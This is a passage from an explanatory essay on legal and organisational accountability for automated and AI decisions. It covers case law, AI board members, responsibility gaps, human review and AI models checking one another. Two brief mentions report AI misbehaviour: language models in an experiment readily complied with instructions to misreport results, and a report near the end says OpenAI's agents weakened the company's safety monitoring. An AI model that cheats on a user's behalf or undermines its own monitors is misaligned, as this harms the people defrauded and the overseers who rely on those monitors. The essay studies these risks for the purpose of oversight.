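However, the majority's test could sometimes help people. If a decision requires thought, an automated demand for money may not be a valid decision either, unless a law like section 495A applies. The case doesn't settle this, because a person started the process and the judges considered only one power in tax law. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Campbell (2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

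### A computer's state of mind

In 2026 the Australian government proposed a much broader permission for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. As introduced, the bill would have let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind". This wording avoids the obstacle in *Pintarich* by declaring that software can perform the mental process the majority said was missing. Brennan and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, no Australian law had expressly authorised the automation of discretionary decisions before. They also objected that the bill restricted people's rights to have automated decisions reviewed.

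The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the purpose more modestly, mentioning administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. It also sets out an amendment requiring the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This notice gives people a little time to understand a system but no power to stop it.

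Parliament passed the bill on 18 and 19 August (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026). The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further change to the automation provisions, but it does include a safeguard that could have helped Robodebt's victims. The agency must tell participants why it thinks they owe money, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the debt.

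Australia still has no general law on automated decisions by government, though the Robodebt inquiry recommended considering one in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) describes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again said it would develop a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). An independent member of parliament then introduced a bill that would let humans override computer-generated decisions. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

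Aged care shows why the power to override software matters. Since 2024 officials have used a tool to decide how much support an older person needs. Human assessors fill in the assessment but, as Brennan and colleagues point out, have to accept the tool's result. The Senate passed a bill to make the tool support the assessor's judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews published *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

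A narrower reform will require organisations covered by Australia's privacy law to describe in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* says the requirement can cover ordinary software and cases in which a person makes the final decision.

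### What directors can hand over

Company directors have more freedom to delegate than officials do. They can leave almost any task to managers, advisers or software, but they have to supervise the result. In the Australian *Centro* case of 2011, directors had relied on their finance staff and an outside auditor when they approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the problem themselves.

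Many large American companies register in Delaware, where courts have developed a duty of oversight for directors from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients. The judge said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

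In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The claim alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. By analogy, directors who let an AI agent approve every payment and never ask about its errors are taking a legal risk.

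The duty is narrow, though. The claimant has to show bad faith, so directors who read a poor report every quarter will probably escape liability. Shareholders usually bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A patient whose claim an insurer's software wrongly refused would have to seek a remedy some other way.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on staff, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Software does not count as staff or as an expert under this rule. A director who votes as a chatbot recommends may therefore have a weaker defence than one who follows the finance director's advice, even if the finance director asked the same chatbot.

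The company also can't appoint the chatbot to its board. Delaware and Australia require every director to be a natural person. The United Kingdom requires at least one, so another company may hold a seat, but software can't because it has no legal personality.

In *Self-Driving Corporations?*, Armour and Eidenmüller (2020) expect pressure on such rules. They think software could first replace human directors in subsidiaries that do one limited job, such as owning a patent and collecting the fees. Company law has mostly tried to stop managers from serving themselves at the shareholders' expense. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that with software in charge, lawmakers would have to worry more about harm to outsiders and about the goals that people give the company.

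Enriques and Zetzsche (2020) are more sceptical in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*. The fallacy is to compare perfect software with imperfect people. Somebody has to choose the software, its data and its objective, and that person may have the same conflicts of interest as any other manager. For example, a chief executive who wants a bigger bonus does not need to persuade the board if he can choose the system that sets bonuses.

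This objection is strong for a large company, where people disagree about what it should do. It matters less for the patent subsidiary, which has few choices to make. But such a company needs little judgement from its directors, so replacing them would save little and would remove the people a court could hold to account.

### An AI board member and an AI minister

Two governments have nevertheless given software a title. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund holds the state's stakes in major companies, including the national oil and gas company and the world's largest uranium producer. The fund said it had trained SKAI on its records, including past board decisions.

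On a board of nine, SKAI's vote decides the result only if the other eight members split evenly. Its analysis could have more effect if other directors come to rely on it, and the people who maintain the system and choose its documents would then also have some influence over the board. If an investment fails, nobody can recover damages from SKAI or ban it from other boards, so only the human directors and the fund can bear the consequences.

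Albania's "AI minister", Diella, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. The national information society agency developed it with Microsoft. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister for public procurement and said it would gradually take over decisions on government tenders to prevent corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

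The president's decree was clearer than the publicity about who is responsible for Diella. It made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for its operation. In law, then, Diella looks more like his project than a fellow minister.

Software can't take bribes, which is an advantage in procurement. But whoever writes the tender requirements can still favour a friend's company, and whoever runs the software can alter how it scores the bids. In December 2025 an Albanian court placed the head and deputy head of the agency behind Diella under house arrest, while prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations concerned the officials' conduct, not Diella's decisions, but they illustrate why Albanians need to know who can change the system.

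### Is there a responsibility gap?

Rama can accept political responsibility for Diella without being able to predict what it will do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such cases create a moral problem. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour if they understood it and could control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its programmer nor its operator could foresee. Blaming either of them would then be unfair, and blaming the machine would be pointless, so nobody is responsible.

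One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't foresee the exact harm. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite. A finance director who gives an AI agent unlimited access to the company's account is in a similar position. This reply is weaker if the director tested the agent carefully and limited its access, but the agent still failed in a way no expert had anticipated.

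Deborah Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to design these systems and whom to make responsible for them. Parliament did this when it treated a program's visa decision as the minister's. A legislature can also make a company pay for harm without proof of fault. Neither measure shows that anyone deserves blame, but a person who lost money may care more about getting it back than about blame.

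In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher (2022) sees some benefit in the responsibility gap. He considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody, and suggests that leaving some of them to machines could spare people a moral burden. That might comfort a doctor who has to ration treatment, but an agency could misuse the same argument to avoid answering for a choice that wasn't tragic, such as refusing to hire enough staff.

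The tracing condition requires that a system's conduct lead back to a person who understands it, partly to prevent gaps in responsibility. But organisations under pressure often have the opposite problem, in that they very quickly blame the wrong person.

### The nearest human

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

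One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane they rarely had to fly by hand at that altitude. Pilot error was part of the cause, but blaming only the pilots leaves out the sensors and the years of automation that had given them so little practice.

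The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona is a harder case. The car was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing her bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Investigators also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

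The driver failed to do her job, so she was more than a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a car that usually drove safely, and had removed a safeguard that might have compensated for a lapse. The law treated her failure as a crime and left Uber's choices to safety investigators and civil claims.

In *Pintarich*, the human's role protected the institution in a different way. Nobody punished the officer for failing to read the letter. Because he hadn't thought about the interest, the tax office didn't have to honour the letter, and the taxpayer bore the cost.

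### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* through 13 experiments, beginning with a die-roll game. Participants privately saw the result of each roll and reported it, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two for a 2, and so on up to six. Over ten rolls, honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, and always reporting a 6 would earn 60.

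In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was much the same.

| Who reports, and how people instruct the machine | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
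| The participant reports | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| Machine, with explicit rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine, with training examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always 6 | About 50% |
| Machine, with a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A participant who cheats with explicit rules has to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". Turning a dial towards profit has the same effect but feels less like lying. Köbis and colleagues explain the results by arguing that cheating feels less wrong when people can get a machine to do it without telling it exactly what to do.

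The stakes were tiny, and some people who would cheat for 25 cents might not falsify a company's accounts. The goal condition is also ambiguous, since a participant might read "maximize profit" as an ordinary business aim. But the researchers wanted to study that ambiguity, and the results held up when they changed the labels on the dial.

In a further study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and such requests were not significantly more common for machines than for humans. In a tax version of the experiment, where the tax went to the Red Cross, participants wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent).

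The human and software agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, humans complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax game. A company that replaces its clerks with software may therefore lose some people who would have refused a dishonest order.

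Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the compliance rates may be out of date. Explicitly forbidding the model to misreport worked better than a general reminder about honesty, and worked best at the end of the user's own instructions. That is an awkward place for a safeguard, because the user may be the one who wants to cheat. The results of the first two studies are less likely to be out of date, because they measured what people asked for and not how a particular model responded.

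The way people instruct software also affects what counts as evidence of wrongdoing. An investigator can prove what someone intended from a rule that turns every 1 into a 6, but not from a dial set to "profit". This is a good reason to hold people answerable for the goals they set as well as the rules they write. A finance director who tells an AI agent to cut supplier costs by 5 per cent hasn't told it to dispute valid invoices, but should have considered that it might.

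## What arrangements keep people in control?

A finance director who is responsible for an AI agent's goals needs a way to tell when the agent pursues them badly. Many governments rely on people who review individual decisions to notice such problems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that this is a mistake and that public agencies should have to justify a system before using it.

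### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 policies: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

His first objection is that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can satisfy the first group of policies by giving a person a nominal role. The second group assumes that people use their discretion well, but judges in several parts of the United States have often detained defendants despite software recommendations to release them. Judges have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies in the third group tend to recommend explaining the software to its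 overseers, but some studies have found that explanations increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

The second objection is that a promise of human review makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that a court should let a score change sentences only if it is good enough to do so, which the judge's discretion doesn't show.

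A reviewer also gives an organisation somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to put such a system into use.

### Approval before use

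Green wants to replace this reliance on reviewers with institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the system. He thinks some uses should be banned outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
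|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| **Trustworthy software** | Mostly or only software decides | Mostly or only people decide |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it has to show that this improves decisions and that people can do the oversight it expects of them. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who will use the system.

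In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed city council approval to use surveillance technology.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted its AI Act, calls for randomised controlled trials to find out whether human oversight works in each high-risk use. It argues that if overseers can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. It cites a then-recent experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

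Publishing a report on Robodebt in advance might have stopped it. An honest report would have had to mention income averaging, which the proposal to Cabinet left out, and lawyers outside the government could have objected before the first letter went out. But democratic approval doesn't guarantee a humane system, since the Dutch parliament passed the harsh law on childcare benefits.

Prior approval can also harm people by delaying software that makes fewer mistakes than staff. This harm is easy to overlook because the people affected never learn of it. Suppose an agency's staff get 100 of every 1,000 monthly claims wrong and the software would get 50 wrong. If approval takes nine months, 450 more people receive wrong rulings than if the agency had used the software from the start. Green would require approval only when the stakes are above a certain level, but delay also does the most damage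 in those cases.

By the time a council votes, the vendor may have replaced the version of the software that the agency tested. The council could instead approve limits on the software's use, such as a purpose, a group of claimants and a maximum error rate, and require a new vote only if the agency wants to go beyond them.

A council also can't foresee every case. It may approve benefits software in March without imagining the roofer who resigns in October because her employer won't provide a harness. Somebody still has to read her statement and be able to change the ruling. Green accepts this and doesn't want to remove reviewers altogether, but he wants agencies to prove that their reviewers help.

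By that standard, Green's own proposal is also unproven, because he gives good reasons to expect public approval to produce better systems but no measurements. Some of the evidence on reviewers is favorable, including Green's own example of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County who resisted many wrong scores.

### Designing for distrust

Johann Laux took up the institutional approach in 2023 and added an idea from democratic theory, "institutionalised distrust". The sociologist Piotr Sztompka had argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are designed around distrust of those in power. Elections, courts and separated powers protect citizens if an official is incompetent or corrupt. Laux wants organisations to design AI oversight on the same assumption, that the people doing the overseeing may be incompetent or corrupt.

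One author derives six principles for oversight. Organisations should justify their oversight, limit how long overseers serve, have groups make important decisions, limit each institution's powers, let people challenge decisions, and publish how the oversight works.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who changes clients every few years is less likely to be lenient with a client to keep its business, but also has less time to learn how each system works. The number of people who should make a decision together also depends on the purpose. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches, which makes it harder for a dishonest person to act alone. If the aim is better judgement, Laux recommends at least three, because two people who disagree can't settle the matter by a vote.

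Green and Laux give companies little detail about what to do day to day. Practical measures differ in which of the five powers that make up control they protect: writing the rule, deciding the case, overriding the decision, switching the system off, and answering for the result.

### Keeping the override usable

An organisation can protect the power to override by recording each override and the reason for it, as COSO suggests for automated transactions. Records show patterns that can't be seen in a single case. The finding about Black and white defendants, for instance, depends on comparing many judges' decisions with the scores they saw.

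An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. A clerk who overrides 1 per cent of decisions may have excellent software or may have stopped checking its output. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the software is really deciding, which gives managers a reason to demand more overrides. But a clerk can meet an override quota by rejecting good invoices. Green adds that an agency that expects to override its software often should improve it or stop using it.

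Records can also discourage the disagreement they are meant to protect. If a clerk has to write a paragraph to disagree with the software but only click to agree, she will agree more often. The company could ask her for reasons in a random sample of cases before she knows the software's answer, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing.

Reviewers keep the power to decide, as well as the power to override, when they have protected time and the authority to disagree. A limit on caseloads is easy to state and check. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer can handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day, so a manager who assigns 300 has plainly given up on review. Without such a limit, reviews can become as short as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim. Time alone isn't enough, though, because a reviewer who has only the software's summary may simply read it more slowly. Limits also tend to give way when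 a backlog builds up.

Overseers can lack authority in ways that are hard to see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A clerk may have an override button but hesitate to use it because her manager asks her to explain every delayed payment. One way to check whether overseers have real authority is to ask what happened to the last five people who disagreed with the software.

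### Planting errors

Override records can't show what a reviewer missed, because nobody knows which of the approved cases were wrong. An organisation can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in the cases they review. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the invoice company's auditors slip 60 false invoices into a clerk's work over several months, and she catches 45. Her catch rate is 75 per cent. Luck affects a result from only 60 invoices, so the auditors should also calculate a margin of error. The usual 95 per cent margin is

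1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percentage points. Her true rate is therefore probably between 64 and 86 per cent. If a colleague catches 50 of 60, or 83 per cent, the company can't yet tell which of them is better. To reduce the margin to five points, the auditors would have to plant almost 300 invoices.

The result also gives a rough idea of how many real errors get through. If the clerk caught 30 real bad invoices over the same period, and that was 75 per cent of them, there were about 40 in total and she missed about ten. Given the margin of error, she may have missed between five and 17. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

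The auditors should also count the good invoices she holds, because a clerk who holds everything would catch every planted error. They have to make sure no planted invoice leads to a real payment. The vendor shouldn't choose the errors, since it would benefit from a flattering result.

Planting errors changes the behaviour it measures. People miss a larger share of the objects they search for when those objects are rare, so a clerk who knows that the auditors plant errors may stay more alert. This helps while the programme lasts, but her score then overestimates how well she would do without it. A weakness that is harder to fix is that the auditors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, which may not include a new kind of fraud.

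### Who can change the rule

An organization can protect its control over the rules its software applies by requiring several people to approve changes. COSO recommends this for changes to thresholds and also suggests expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts. Without an expiry date, an exception that a manager made for a busy week in December could still hide suspicious payments three years later.

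Knight Capital, where nobody checked the faulty installation, is some evidence for requiring a second person to approve software changes. But that person can rubber-stamp a change just as a clerk can an invoice. The approver needs to see what the change will do, for example that the software will pay 1,200 more invoices a month without review. Approval also can't cover a vendor's updates unless the contract lets the company test them first.

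An independent audit protects the same power and also makes managers answer for the result. The audit of Medicare's fraud detection system, for example, cut the savings figure officials had claimed by more than two-thirds. Audits fail if the auditor needs the client's goodwill, can't examine the system because of a vendor's contract, or has no way to make anyone act on the findings. Robodebt kept running even though several bodies looked into it.

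Rotation is meant to stop overseers from becoming too friendly with those they check. A company might change its auditors every five years, or move clerks between suppliers. Rotation protects the power to override and the duty to answer for the result, because a newcomer has less reason to hide a predecessor's mistakes. The argument for it in AI oversight is mostly theoretical, and rotating people means losing experience. Laux would combine some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

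### Letting the affected person object

An appeal lets the person affected by a decision start the process of overriding it, and makes the organisation answer for the result. It can also bring in facts that reviewers may not have. An unemployment claimant, for example, knows why she resigned. In Michigan, the high success rate of appeals was a clear sign that MiDAS, the state's automated unemployment system, was making wrong decisions.

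However, few people appealed. Green found that 12 of the policies he studied give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. He objects that this leaves it to people who have already been harmed to challenge the decision, when they may not know their rights and may wait a long time for a remedy. An agency can reduce the harm by not collecting a disputed debt until it has decided the appeal.

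Appeals can also correct one case without fixing the cause of the error, as they did under Robodebt. An agency could treat each successful appeal as evidence about similar cases. If three claimants win because the software ignored unsafe working conditions, the agency should search its past refusals for others with the same complaint. It should also recheck a random sample of cases in which nobody appealed.

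### Switching off and carrying on

A tested shutdown protects people's power to switch the system off. Knight's staff had that power but didn't know when to use it. The company decides in advance who can order a shutdown and what should trigger one, such as €50,000 of payments that nobody can explain within an hour. It then tests the shutdown on a normal working day. The test may show that the clerk who first notices a problem can't reach anyone allowed to stop the software, or that some payments go out twice when the software restarts.

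Shutting down the software is of little use if the company can't work without it. If a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and each takes five minutes to process by hand, the work takes about 40 hours every working day. If only two clerks remain, they could process about 40 per cent of the invoices, and somebody would have to decide which suppliers wait to be paid. Even a sensible manager might leave faulty software running to avoid this.

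Staff who can still do the work therefore protect the powers to decide, to override the software and to switch it off. The company could match invoices by hand for one day a month, which would take about 40 hours of work. The evidence for this is indirect and includes the Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate and the Allegheny staff's success in resisting wrong scores. It is unclear how much practice is enough to preserve a skill. A monthly exercise can also become a formality, especially if the company picks a quiet day and easy invoices.

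### Giving the checking to software

All of these measures take people's time. Checking all 10,000 invoices by hand would take 833 hours a month, but a second AI model could check them overnight. COSO argues that generative AI can help govern generative AI, for example by comparing the outputs of independent models to detect inconsistency, bias or declining accuracy. Much of this work would be impractical for people at that scale. COSO also points out that the monitoring systems themselves need monitoring.

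Many organisations already arrange their checks in layers, using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and manage its risks. The second is specialists, such as a compliance team, who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board.

Software can help with each line. In the invoice company, one model might approve payments, a second might monitor them for the compliance team, and a third might select payments for the auditors to test. But if all three are copies of the same vendor's model, a forged invoice that gets past the first may get past the others too, so in practice the three lines would offer little more protection than one.

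### When two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss 5 per cent of bad invoices. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same invoice in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases. Usually the misses are related, because some forgeries are harder for everybody to spot. A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely. It is 0 if one checker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same invoices. If each checker misses a share m of the bad invoices, the share that both miss is

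m² + ρm(1 − m).

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With a correlation of 0.5, the checkers jointly miss about 2.6 per cent of bad invoices, more than ten times as many as independent checkers would.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both, per 10,000 bad invoices | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
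|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 144 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 263 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 500 | None |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 language models whether factual claims were true and found that the errors in the models' written answers had a correlation of about 0.25 (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*).

Buying the second checker from a different developer did little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also used tools that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one tool, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another tool, that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a company would do better to measure how often a particular pair fails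 together than to rely on the models coming from different developers.

Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about as much as

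9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in 11.

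This was a hard test, since people also disagree about many of these sentences. Newer models now outperform several of the models on the panel. People share errors too, but less than the models do. On the same measure, the human judges were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

The problem extends beyond ambiguous sentences. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

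*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, adds that correlations between pairs of models can make a panel look safer than it is. On open-ended mathematics and coding questions, and on science questions without multiple-choice answers, the share of questions that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times as high as those correlations implied.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be shared. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Suppose both checkers improve until they miss 2 per cent of bad invoices instead of 5, while the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Payments become safer, because the two checkers together now miss about 1 per cent of bad invoices instead of 1.4. But the second check becomes less useful, catching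 only 49 per cent of what the first one misses, down from 71.

### Models that judge their own work

A model may also overrate its own output. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Differences in answer quality wouldn't explain this gap, because it compares rankings of the same answers.

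Clear criteria don't eliminate a model's bias toward its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge output against requirements that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a test. GPT-5's verdicts on code were right 97 per cent of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Other models showed a much smaller bias or none. On a test of following instructions, using a panel of five models as judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

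It is less clear that the models favour their own work because it is theirs. A model that writes faulty code probably misinterpreted the problem, and it may do so again when it checks the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which compares how often a model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer to the same question. If the two rates are equal, the difficulty of the question explains the mistake.

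Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed another possible cause of self-preference, the model's writing style. Their ten models judged sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognise. The self-preference disappeared when the models didn't know who had made a selection. When selections were labelled, the models gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to the rest, even if the labels were false.

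Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible precaution that takes almost no effort. It isn't enough on its own, since Ansari and colleagues found a clear bias even with names hidden, and revealing them slightly reduced it. A model can also approve its own bad payment because it makes the same mistake twice, and the money is lost whether or not the model recognised its own work.

### A different kind of check

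A less accurate second checker can be more useful than a more accurate one if it relies on different evidence from the first. Suppose the first checker misses 5 per cent of bad invoices and the second misses 20 per cent, but their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 1 per cent of bad invoices. Two checkers that each miss 5 per cent would together miss 2.6 per cent if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

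The second check could be a fixed rule that compares the totals, a bank's confirmation of the account holder's name, or a phone call to a number from the original contract. COSO includes fixed algorithms among the benchmarks for checking a model's output. Likewise, a clerk who reads only the model's summary of an invoice is likely to share its errors, but may avoid them by phoning the warehouse.

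Gorbett and colleagues describe another test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The company separately asks each model whether the invoice is above the order price and whether it is at or below that price. If a model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and if two models do this on the same invoice, they share an error. But a model passes the test if its answers are wrong but consistent with each other, and models trained to be consistent will rarely fail it.

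The software that approves payments shouldn't be able to change the software that monitors it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A company can apply segregation of duties by denying the payment agent permission to edit the monitor's settings or logs.

When the two checkers disagree, the company can send the invoice to a clerk. When both approve a bad invoice, nobody is alerted, so staff also need to recheck a random sample of the invoices that both approved. If they recheck 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the invoices both approved are bad. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours a month, compared with 833 hours to check every invoice.
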